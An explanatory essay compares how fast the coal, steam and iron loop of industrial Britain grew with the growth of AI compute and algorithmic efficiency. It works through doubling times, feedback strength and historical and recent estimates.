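# Why the coal, steam and iron loop took decades, and whether AI research can run faster

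## The two loops and how their speed is measured

In industrial Britain, coal, steam engines and iron each made the others cheaper or more plentiful. Coal fuelled the engines, the engines drained the mines and blew air into the furnaces, and the furnaces made iron for more engines, pumps and rails. This is a feedback loop, a system in which part of the output becomes a later input. The loop was a central part of the Industrial Revolution, but the quantities in it took a decade or more to double.

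Artificial intelligence (AI) now has its own feedback loop. AI companies use their current systems to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and spend the revenue from current systems on more computing chips. The computing power behind AI and the efficiency of its algorithms have doubled in months. Some researchers expect AI-driven research to quicken that pace, while others expect it to meet delays and shortages like those that may have slowed the coal, steam and iron loop. Comparing the two loops requires a clear description of one turn of each and a measure of speed that applies to both mining and software.

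### One turn in coal, steam and iron

Mine shafts sunk below the water table filled with water that had to be lifted out continually. One colliery in Warwickshire used 500 horses to do this, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018). In 1700 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger whose firm built mining machinery, began experimenting with an engine to replace horses, and he had one working by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled down one end of a heavy beam, and the other end raised the pump rods in the shaft.

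The engine wasted a lot of coal because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to heat it again. It was also expensive to build. Saylor Academy's *The Shift to Coal* explains that mine owners bought it anyway because coal was cheap at the pit head and the engine opened deep seams that nobody had been able to work. To complete this step and get more coal, an owner had to raise the money, build the engine and its house, and sink a deeper shaft.

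Some of that coal eventually went to make iron. Ironmakers had smelted ore with charcoal because the impurities in raw coal spoiled the metal. Coke, which is coal baked to remove those impurities, came into use from about 1710, but a column on the economics site VoxEU, based on the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates, describes many decades of trial and error before coal or coke could replace charcoal. A blast furnace also needs a strong current of air. Waterwheels drove the bellows at first, and some early steam engines only pumped water back up to the wheel. According to Macmillan's university history textbook, ironmakers adopted steam-driven bellows after 1770, which greatly increased the output of pig iron, the crude metal a blast furnace produces.

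Pig iron is brittle. In the 1780s Henry Cort developed the puddling furnace, in which skilled workers stirred the molten metal and raked off lumps of purer iron, which he rolled in steam-powered mills. Foundries and forges could now supply cylinders, pumps and rails in quantity. A good engine still required someone to learn to bore a large cylinder accurately enough for the piston to fit. The finished engine went to a mine or a furnace, and the rails carried coal to both. *The Triumvirate* (2021), an essay on the history of technology, traces this loop from mine to furnace to engine and back to the mine.

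By those dates, the loop took more than half a century to close, from Newcomen's engine to the steam-driven bellows. For much of the eighteenth century, engines helped the mines but did little for the furnaces. In *Power to the People*, Kander, Malanima and Warde (2013) call a set of parts that need one another in this way a development block. Coal, steam power and the new smelting methods formed one, together with the infrastructure and institutions around them, and a block of that size can leave a long gap between an invention and its widespread use. They also describe an effect that kept the loop going once it had closed. A more efficient furnace or engine uses less coal for each unit of work, but it also makes the work cheaper, and the extra demand can raise total coal use.

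### One turn in AI

AI development has two feedback loops. In the software loop, AI helps find better algorithms, which make AI better, while the stock of chips stays fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure this loop's output as algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a new method reaches the same capability with half as many operations, efficiency has doubled.

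A turn of the AI research loop starts with an idea. An AI system might suggest a better rule for adjusting a network during training, or write the code to test a researcher's suggestion. A person or an AI system then tests the idea on small models, which uses experimental compute (computing spent on testing ideas rather than training a model for release). If the idea works, the company trains a new model with it, checks the result and uses the new model in the next round of research. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) lists the steps as generating, evaluating, training and deploying, and counts the human researchers as part of the system.

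Each turn of the AI research loop requires training runs and tests of whether the idea works, whether it still works at large scale, and whether the new model is fit to use, but no digging or hauling. The time this takes depends on which part of the system is being improved. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, gives a range that starts at seconds for an AI that rewrites its own scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions). He gives months for better methods of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

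The hardware loop passes through chips, power and data centres. In its simplest form, which is commercial, a more capable model brings in more revenue, and the company spends it on computing for training, experiments and running the AI systems that do research. Higher sales can also bring in more training data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this form can operate across a whole economy or inside one firm, and they think the one-firm version is plainly under way. In another form of the loop, AI helps engineers design better chips or better machines for making chips.

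The hardware loop is the more similar of the two to the coal, steam and iron loop, because a good deal has to be built and moved. A factory makes the chips, carriers ship them, and builders put up a data centre with cooling and a supply of electricity. For new kinds of chip, the factory's engineers must also learn to print finer circuits with few enough defects. The loop is shortest when it only involves buying another batch of an existing chip. It is much longer when it requires new manufacturing technology. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits today, would take decades.

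### Doubling time, generation time and growth per turn

Three measures describe the speed of any of these loops. The doubling time is how long a quantity, such as tons of coal or operations per second, takes to double at its current rate of growth. The generation time is how long one full turn of the loop takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Growth per turn is the factor by which one turn multiplies the quantity.

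A short derivation connects them. Let the quantity start at Q, let each turn take a time T, and let each turn multiply the quantity by g. After a time t the loop has made t/T turns, so the quantity stands at Q × g^(t/T). It has doubled when g^(t/T) = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives (t/T) × ln g = ln 2, and therefore

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln(growth per turn).

In an invented example, each turn of either loop multiplies output by 1.5, so output doubles every 1.71 turns or so (ln 2 / ln 1.5). If a turn takes eight years, because somebody has to sink a shaft and build a furnace, output doubles in about 13.7 years. If a turn takes three months, output doubles in about 5 months. The 32-fold difference in speed comes entirely from the length of the turn.

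A loop with short turns can still grow slowly. One that takes three months per turn but adds only 1 per cent each time needs about 70 turns to double, which is more than 17 years, so it grows more slowly than the eight-year loop above. Ord similarly points out that a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two.

Historical output figures show only the doubling time. Wrigley's *The Path to Sustained Growth* reports that coal consumption roughly doubled in each half-century between the reigns of Elizabeth I and Victoria. If all of that growth had come from a loop with an eight-year turn, each turn would have added about 12 per cent, compared with about 41 per cent for a 25-year turn. The same figures therefore fit either a fairly quick loop with poor returns or a slow loop with good ones. Telling these apart takes evidence of how long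 a pit or a furnace took to build and how much more coal or iron it yielded.

### Speed and acceleration

A loop with a constant generation time and constant growth per turn produces exponential growth. Its doubling time may be very short, but it never gets shorter. Much of the argument about AI concerns something stronger, namely whether progress will speed itself up. (Ord cautions that speed alone could be dangerous. If AI merely made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive every year without any further acceleration.)

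Whether a loop accelerates depends on its feedback strength, the percentage by which the rate of new improvement rises when the level already reached rises by 1 per cent. Economists call such a ratio of percentage changes an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues calculate feedback strength for the software loop by tracing every path from the present level of algorithmic efficiency to new improvements in it, multiplying the elasticities along each path, and adding the results.

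The basic model has two feedback paths. The direct path runs from existing algorithms to new ones, and its elasticity reflects how much past discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. The other path runs through AI, as better algorithms make AI more capable and it then finds further improvements. As a made-up example, suppose the direct path has an elasticity of 0.5, 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.5 per cent. The path through AI then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total feedback strength is 0.9. If AI became more useful in research, so that 1 per cent more capability raised the rate of improvement by 0.75 per cent, that path would contribute 0.6 and the total would be 1.1.

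If the feedback strength stays at a value E and nothing outside the loop changes, each doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore take longer and longer when E is below 1, as at 0.9, and less and less time when it is above 1, as at 1.1. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| Feedback strength | Growth rate as the level rises | Length of the first four doublings, in years |
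|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.5 | Rises | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 |

Below one, progress continues but slows. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Above one, progress speeds up through its own feedback, even with no growth in human labour or computing supplied from outside, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. By their rough calibration, AI has not yet reached this point. The doubling times in the bottom row never total more than about 3.4 years, however many are counted, so on paper the quantity becomes infinite at that date. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, and both he and Burtsev find that the time each turn of the loop takes limits how explosive the growth can be.

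Adding the hardware loop complicates the calculation, because chips and data now accumulate alongside algorithms. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test. It divides the strength of the path through AI by one minus the direct elasticity, which in the made-up example gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and then adds the paths that run through money. If 1 per cent more capability brings in 1 per cent more revenue, investment in chips rises in proportion, and 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.3 per cent, the spending loop adds 0.3 and brings the total to 1.1. The software and spending loops would then accelerate together, although neither would alone.

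All of these elasticities can change as a technology advances, so a value above one today may not stay above one next year. Some algorithms can only be improved up to a limit. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, low-level code already runs the chips at half of their possible efficiency, so further work on it can at most double that efficiency. Growth may therefore speed up for a while and then stall.

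### Growth that comes from outside the loop

Feedback strength describes what a loop does when outside inputs stay fixed, which they seldom do in practice. For example, annual coal consumption in England and Wales rose from 6,930 terajoules in the 1560s to 84,000 in the first decade of the 1700s, according to VoxEU's table of energy use. It doubled about every 39 years, all before Newcomen's engine. Much of the early growth came from household fires, above all in London, which ships supplied from the pits near the Tyne. Over the next century and a half, with engines at work, consumption doubled about every 35 years on average, although growth was slow at first and much faster towards the end. The two averages are so close that they hardly show which period had the steam engine. The engine may still have been essential, since growth could well have stalled without it once the shallow seams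 ran out.

Population growth is another outside cause. From the 1560s to the 1850s, coal consumption rose more than 240-fold, or nearly eight doublings. England's population more than quintupled, which accounts for about two and a half of those doublings. Total consumption doubled about every 36 years, while consumption per head doubled roughly every half-century, the pace Wrigley gives. Part of the population growth may itself have resulted from industrial growth, and that part would belong to a wider loop. Scholars still disagree about how much coal mattered. Stern (2020) counts Wrigley among the many who think it was crucial to the Industrial Revolution, and Gregory Clark and David Jacks among those who do not.

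In AI, the outside inputs include investors' money and the researchers and chips it pays for. Suppose the direct path is the only feedback, with a strength of 0.5, and 1 per cent more research effort produces 0.5 per cent more improvement. In the standard model of research that Cunningham and colleagues start from, efficiency then settles into growing at the same rate as effort. If investors paid for effort to triple every year, efficiency would also triple every year, doubling in under eight months. Progress would slow down if effort stopped growing, though someone looking only at the curve might take it for a powerful feedback loop.

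Burtsev uses a different model and also concludes that more computing, spending or researchers can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. He adds that a loop that has only just crossed the threshold can be mistaken for ordinary progress, because it amplifies itself so weakly at first and a benchmark curve alone will not show the change.

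## How fast British coal, iron and steam engines improved

Between 1700 and 1860, British coal output doubled about every 33 years on average. Pig iron output doubled about every 21 years over much the same period. The average fuel efficiency of pumping engines doubled about every 22 years from 1769, when usable averages begin, until the 1840s. Progress was uneven. Iron output hardly grew before 1750 but doubled about every 13 years from the 1780s, and the average engine barely improved for long periods.

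The table gives the long averages and a faster period within each. Engine efficiency is given as duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could lift one foot by burning a fixed quantity of coal, here 94 pounds.

| Series and period | Start | End | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal output, 1700 to 1860 | 3.0 million tons | 84.0 million tons | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Coal output, 1831 to 1854 | 31.5 million tonnes | 65.7 million tonnes | 3.3% | 22 years |
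| Pig iron output, 1700s to 1850s | 24,000 tonnes | 3.11 million tonnes | 3.3% | 21 years |
| Pig iron output, 1780s to 1850s | 71,000 tonnes | 3.11 million tonnes | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Average duty, 1769 to 1844 | 6.3 million | 60 to 70 million | about 3.2% | about 22 years |
| Average duty, 1813 to 1844 | about 20 million | 60 to 70 million | about 4% | 17 to 20 years |

The long pig iron row shows how the calculation works. Its values are averages for the decades 1700–9 and 1850–9, which are 150 years apart.

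growth factor = 3,106,000 / 24,000 = 129.4

continuous growth rate = ln 129.4 / 150 = 4.863 / 150 = 0.0324

growth per year = e^0.0324 − 1 = 3.3 per cent

doubling time = ln 2 / 0.0324 = 21.4 years

The doubling time is calculated from only the first and last values, and an error in either matters less over a longer period. If the true figure for 1700–9 were 20 per cent higher or lower, the doubling time would still be between 20 and 22 years. The coal row covers only 23 years, so it is much more sensitive to such errors. A 10 per cent error in the 1831 figure would put the doubling time between 19 and 25 years.

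### Coal

Allen (2023), in *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842*, puts British output at about 0.23 million tonnes a year in the 1560s, a figure he takes from the historian John Hatcher, and at 31.5 million tonnes in 1831. That is a 137-fold increase, or one doubling about every 37 years. For later dates there is an annual series, NBER's *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, published by an American economic research institute. It starts in 1854 with 64.7 million long tons. (A long ton is 2,240 pounds, only 1.6 per cent more than a tonne, so confusing the two does little harm.)

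Historians have had to piece together the totals for earlier years. They know most about coal that went by sea, because officials taxed it and kept records. According to Warde's *The rise of coal*, the north-eastern pits that supplied London by ship produced about half of English and Welsh coal between 1560 and 1700. Much of the rest went to customers near the pit and left fewer records, so estimates of it are probably less reliable.

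The standard modern estimates for the eighteenth century come from Michael Flinn's history of the British coal industry. He put output at about 3.0 million tons in 1700, 5.2 million in 1750, 15.0 million in 1800 and 30.4 million in 1830. On those figures, the doubling time fell from about 62 years in the first half of the eighteenth century to 33 in the second half and 30 between 1800 and 1830. It fell again to about 20 years between 1830 and 1860. Growth would speed up like this in a loop with a feedback strength above one, but a growing population and other outside causes could have had the same effect. Growth slowed after 1860, with output rising from 84.0 million long tons that year to 287.4 million in 1913, doubling about every 30 years.

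Estimates of how fast coal output grew can vary a lot by source. A royal commission reported in 1871 that output had been 2.6 million tons in 1700, 4.8 million in 1750 and 10.1 million in 1795, as quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history. The first two figures are fairly close to Flinn's, but the third is well below his 15.0 million for 1800. The commission's figures imply a doubling time of 42 years after 1750, compared with 33 from Flinn's. The commission also reported that output rose by a third between 1790 and 1795, a rate that would double it in about 12 years. A jump like that in a reconstructed series is more likely to come from patchy evidence than from a sudden increase in mining.

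Even with annual figures, the doubling time depends on the dates chosen. Coal output stayed at about 65 million long tons from 1854 to 1858, then rose to 84.0 million by 1860, though fuller reporting may explain some of the jump. Measured from 1831, the doubling time is 25 years if the series ends in 1858 and 20 years if it ends in 1860.

Warde estimates that growth may have reached 3 per cent a year even before the steam engine, during the reign of James I (1603 to 1625). At that rate output would have doubled in 23 years, nearly as fast as it grew between 1831 and 1854, although the industry was far smaller.

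### Pig iron

The iron figures in the table come from *The Revolution in Metallurgy*, lecture notes by the economic historian Munro (2012), who calculated them from Philip Riden's 1977 estimates. Output rose only from 24,000 tonnes a year in 1700–9 to 29,500 in 1750–9. At that rate, it would have taken about 170 years to double. But output reached 71,000 tonnes a year in the 1780s, 253,000 in the 1800s and 1.7 million in the 1840s.

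The doubling time therefore depends heavily on the starting date. Measured to the 1850s, it is 21 years from the 1700s, 15 from the 1750s and 13 from the 1780s. Two commonly used single-year figures, 68,000 tons in 1788 and about 2.5 million in 1850, give 12 years. The longer periods include decades when most furnaces still burned charcoal, so they are a better guide to how long the whole change took, while the shorter ones are a better guide to the coal, steam and iron loop once it had closed.

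For most of the eighteenth century nobody recorded national pig iron output, so Riden and others estimated it by multiplying the number of furnaces by an average output per furnace. Peter King objects to this method in a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *The Production of the Iron Industry*, because the result depends on the average chosen, and furnaces varied a lot in how long they ran. He instead estimates pig iron from the output of the forges, which turned it into bar iron and ran more steadily from year to year. A forge used about 1.35 tons of pig iron for each ton of bar. If a contemporary list is right that the forges made 18,500 tons of bar in 1749, they used about 25,000 tons of pig iron, a small part of it from America.

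That is close to Munro's figures for the 1740s and 1750s. The two methods agree less well for 1758 to 1782, when counting furnaces gives almost 24,000 tons of charcoal iron a year, about 6,000 more than the forges seem to have needed.

King also examined the 1788 figure in *Iron in 1790* (2011). It comes from lists of furnaces by county, which add up to 14,500 tons of charcoal iron and 53,800 tons of coke iron. Riden thought the survey might date from about 1785, but King argues that it dates from around 1790 and gives the output of 1788. The disagreement hardly affects the growth rate, since moving the start from 1788 to 1785 lengthens the doubling time only from 11.9 to 12.5 years.

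Whether 1788 was a normal year matters more, and King concludes in his thesis that it was not. Charcoal furnaces apparently made more than 590 tons each that year, against about 400 a few years earlier, which he attributes to a sudden rise in demand from forges using a new process. He also suspects that the compiler missed some coke iron, which would make the total too low. The two errors partly cancel, though it is unclear by how much.

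Another estimate, for the end of 1791, totals about 89,400 tons. Compared with the 1788 total, it implies that output was growing at a rate that would double it in under eight years. However, its compiler multiplied a weekly output for each coke furnace by 52. King points out that no furnace could run like that for long, because the lining needed periodic replacement and sites that relied on water power often worked only part of the year.

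The later figures have problems too. In the notes to *Dataset*, King describes his figures for the 1830s as of questionable reliability and says he overlooked charcoal ironmaking that survived in Shropshire in the early nineteenth century. Errors of this size could badly distort measured growth in a single decade, but they make little difference over a period in which output multiplied more than 40 times.

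Output from a new process can grow much faster than an industry's total output, as bar iron shows. From 1775 to 1800, output from the new coal-fuelled methods of making bar iron grew by 19 per cent a year on King's estimates, doubling about every four years. Much of this replaced iron that charcoal forges had been making. Total bar output fell during the American War of Independence and did not pass its 1770 level until 1784. It then grew by 6.6 per cent a year for two decades, doubling in about 11 years. Bar output had also grown quickly when the blast furnace spread through England between the 1540s and the 1580s, by 4.5 per cent a year, but it was flat or slowly falling for much of the following century.

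### Measuring an engine by its coal

Duty is the number of pounds of water an engine could lift one foot by burning a bushel of coal. It measures how efficiently the engine used fuel. Coal and iron output measure only quantity, so duty is the closest measure of technical quality in this loop. James Watt, whose improved engine went into service in 1776, named the measure, but the engineer John Smeaton had already used a very similar one. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) reports that the engines Smeaton surveyed around Newcastle in 1769 had an average duty of 5.59 million pounds.

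Engine duties quoted per bushel are hard to compare because a bushel measures volume, and its weight varied with the coal. A bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds, while in Cornwall, where the mines burned Welsh coal, it weighed 94. An engine with a duty of 5.59 million on the lighter bushel would manage about 6.3 million on the heavier one (5.59 × 94 / 84), and the table uses this adjusted figure. Later reports often used the hundredweight of 112 pounds, so an engine rated at 60 million per Cornish bushel would be rated at about 71.5 million, an apparent gain of 19 per cent. Correcting for weight still leaves differences in coal quality, since good Welsh coal gave more heat per pound than most.

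The other common mistake is to compare an average with a record. In 1772 Smeaton built an improved Newcomen engine with a duty of 9.45 million, 69 per cent above the Newcastle average of 1769. But the working engines he surveyed in Cornwall in 1779 averaged only 7.1 million per Cornish bushel, or about 6.3 million per Newcastle bushel. So the average engine of 1779 was about 13 per cent better than the average engine of 1769, and even that compares two different districts. Records were still far above averages in 1835, when a trial of one engine at the Fowey Consols mine in Cornwall recorded about 125 million and the Cornish average was below 50 million.

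Duty also doesn't measure how much steam power was available in total. Calculating that would require the size and working life of every engine. The historians John Kanefsky and John Robey listed all the known engines built in eighteenth-century Britain, but a count of engines built includes those that had stopped working. Horsepower was also not a fixed unit at first. Smeaton estimated that a horse did 23,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, while Watt set the horsepower at 33,000.

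Cylinder size gives a rough idea of how the power of a single engine grew. The pressure and speed of a Newcomen engine could change very little, so its power depended mainly on the area of its piston. A table of engine sizes published in 1721 stopped at cylinders 40 inches in diameter, while builders in the 1770s commonly made cylinders of 48, 60 and 72 inches. A 72-inch piston has 3.2 times the area of a 40-inch one, so the power of a large engine had roughly tripled in about 50 years, doubling every 30 years or so.

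### Long pauses between improvements

Duty rose unevenly rather than by a steady 3 per cent a year. For half a century after the 1720s, improvements to the Newcomen engine were mostly small. Iron replaced copper in the boilers and brass in the cylinders, which made engines cheaper and allowed larger ones, but did little to improve their fuel efficiency. Smeaton then got better performance from the old design by building an experimental engine at his house and changing one part at a time. He drew up a table of the best proportions for engines of different powers.

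Watt's improvement went further because it removed a conflict in the design, where the cylinder had to be cool for a good vacuum but hot to save fuel. In 1765 he solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. The first full-size engines followed only in 1776, partly because they needed more accurately made valves and cylinders than the Newcomen engine did.

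A 1793 survey of Watt's engines in Cornwall found an average duty of about 19.6 million, 2.8 times the Cornish average of 1779. That implies a doubling in under ten years, by far the fastest improvement in the record. But most of the gain came from replacing older engines with Watt's, and the average stopped improving once the mines had switched. In 1813 it was still only about 20 million.

By then the Cornish mines had started publishing monthly results for their engines in *Lean's Engine Reporter*. The average rose to between 60 and 70 million by 1844, as engineers used steam at higher pressure and let it expand in the cylinder. It stopped rising after the mid-1840s and slipped back in the 1850s. The rise is the best-documented period of improvement in the early steam engine, though the sample is imperfect because mines took part by choice and the set of engines changed from month to month.

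The choice of dates therefore affects the doubling time even more for duty than for output. Duty's doubling time was about ten years from 1779 to 1793. There is no growth to measure from 1793 to 1813, and from 1813 to 1844 the doubling time was 17 to 20 years.

### The physical limit on a heat engine

Coal and iron output could go on doubling for as long as there was ore and coal to dig and somebody to buy the product. Engine efficiency could not. No engine can turn more than all of the heat in its fuel into work, and the real limit is much lower. A steam engine gets work from heat as it passes from the hot boiler to the cooler condenser, and some of that heat must always leave at the cold end. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the principle in 1824. In its modern form, with both temperatures counted from absolute zero, the limit is

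maximum efficiency = 1 − (condenser temperature / steam temperature).

Steam at atmospheric pressure is at 100°C, or 373 degrees above absolute zero. With a condenser at 40°C, or 313 degrees above absolute zero, an engine can convert at most 1 − 313/373, or about 16 per cent, of the steam's heat into work. At 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, roughly what Cornish boilers carried, steam is at about 142°C and the limit rises to 25 per cent. Hotter steam would raise the limit further, but it would require boilers strong enough to hold the higher pressure.

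To compare real engines with these limits, Nuvolari equates a duty of 1 million with a thermal efficiency of about 0.15 per cent, assuming average coal. By this rule, the Newcastle engines of 1769 turned about 0.8 per cent of the heat in their coal into work, and Smeaton's improved engine about 1.4 per cent. The same rule puts the Cornish average of 1844 at 9 or 10 per cent, which is too high because Cornwall's bushel was heavier and its coal was better than average. Correcting for both gives perhaps 6 or 7 per cent.

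Watt also had an idea of a limit, a perfect engine that would use one cylinderful of steam at atmospheric pressure for each stroke and condense it in a perfect vacuum. On modern figures for the heat in steam, it would convert about 7 per cent of the heat into work. This limit applied only to engines that worked this way. The best Cornish engines exceeded it by using higher pressure and expansion, but they could not have exceeded Carnot's limit.

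Raising a steam engine's efficiency from 0.8 per cent to the 25 per cent limit for a Cornish boiler would take about five doublings. The average engine's efficiency had doubled roughly three times by the 1840s, and the remaining two doublings would have required an engine with no friction, no leaks and no heat lost up the chimney. Pig iron output, meanwhile, doubled seven times between the 1700s and the 1850s.

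## How fast AI computing and algorithms have grown

British pig iron output took 150 years to double seven times. The world's stock of AI chips would do the same in about four years at its average pace since 2022. Other measures of AI hardware have doubled every 5 to 13 months. Algorithmic efficiency has probably doubled about every eight months, but estimates range from two months to about twenty.

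Researchers usually report growth in AI as a factor per year. Growth of 3.3 times a year, for example, means doubling every 7.0 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 3.3).

### Training compute

Companies seldom publish the training compute of their models, so researchers often estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates a factor of about 5 a year for leading language models since 2020. Its 90 per cent interval is 4 to 6, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months.

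These rates may no longer hold. Cunningham and colleagues note that there is little public data on the training compute of models since 2024. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4, which xAI trained in 2025 or earlier with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Anson Ho of Epoch AI writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, the largest runs now use less compute than the old trend would predict.

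Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reconstructed the company's total for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. The total grew at a nearly constant exponential rate, though they had to guess which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

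### Chips, supercomputers and data centres

The stock of chips is easier to estimate because chipmakers report their sales. Epoch AI expresses each type of chip as a number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, based on peak speed. It finds that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents.

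Growth has since slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There were some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The nine-month figure is for new chips and the seven-month figure is for all chips, so the two can differ for a while even when sales grow at a steady rate. Suppose sales grow 2.5 times every year, from 1 unit to 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6. The stock, or running total, is then 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4 units. It grows 3.5 times in the first year, 2.8 in the second and 2.6 in the third, and its growth keeps falling towards 2.5 times a year. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from November 2026, has compute capacity growing 2.6 times in a year, which would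 double it in just under nine months. An older Epoch AI series covering only Nvidia's chips shows a similar pace over a longer period, with their total computing power growing about 2.3 times a year since 2019 and doubling every ten months.

The measured growth rate depends on the unit, just as an engine's measured duty depended on the weight of a bushel of coal. Peak speed measures how many operations a chip could perform if data always reached it in time. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data in and out of memory, grew faster, at 4.1 times a year according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, rose 4.6 times in the year when peak computing capacity rose 2.6 times.

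Pilz and colleagues collected public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, and the cost of acquiring them doubled every 13 months. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents that month to 300,000 in June 2025.

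Electrical power grew more slowly than computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It puts the total power draw of AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

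### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

In principle, measuring algorithmic efficiency only requires repeating an old result with new methods. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about one seven-hundredth of the original effort. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or about once every nine months.

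Most estimates instead compare released models, using each model's release date, capability score and estimated training compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year, halving every eight months. This became the standard figure, but it depends on the assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Ho has since acknowledged Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

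Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated that AI algorithms improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. To see how much capability rises with compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. They attributed growth in capability that more compute could not explain to better algorithms.

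Prices provide another way to estimate algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models. It estimated that algorithmic progress accounted for a factor of about 3 a year, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This agrees well with the other figures, but it measures the cost of running a model, which can fall without any change in the cost of training one.

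### Why the estimates range from 1.5 to 60 times a year

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the gains by training small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and changing one component at a time. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to Transformers, improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would have given.

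They then trained both types of network at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, on Ho's reading of the results. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, implied a gain of 352 times from the switch to early Transformers. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year. At 10^16 operations the total gain was only about 20 times, or a doubling roughly every two and a half years.

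The large-scale figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stopped below 10^18 operations. It is also closer to the standard estimate than it first appears, because the 2024 study's total gain of 22,000 times would be 2.5 times a year over the same 11 years, rather than the 2.8 that an eight-month doubling implies.

If a method's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise only because companies train larger models. This matters for whether AI could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. The measured rate of growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models that all use one improvement, which makes them twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but does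 not grow when measured against the ordinary Transformer.

The highest estimates measure catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusted most gave a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60.

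The individual lines varied widely. One fell by a factor of only 2.1 a year, but it ran through just two models released five weeks apart. Another fell by a factor of about 30,000. A critic in the discussion of Scher's post suspected that the result depended on two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16, while the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median therefore does not depend on those two models, although later models may also score better because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

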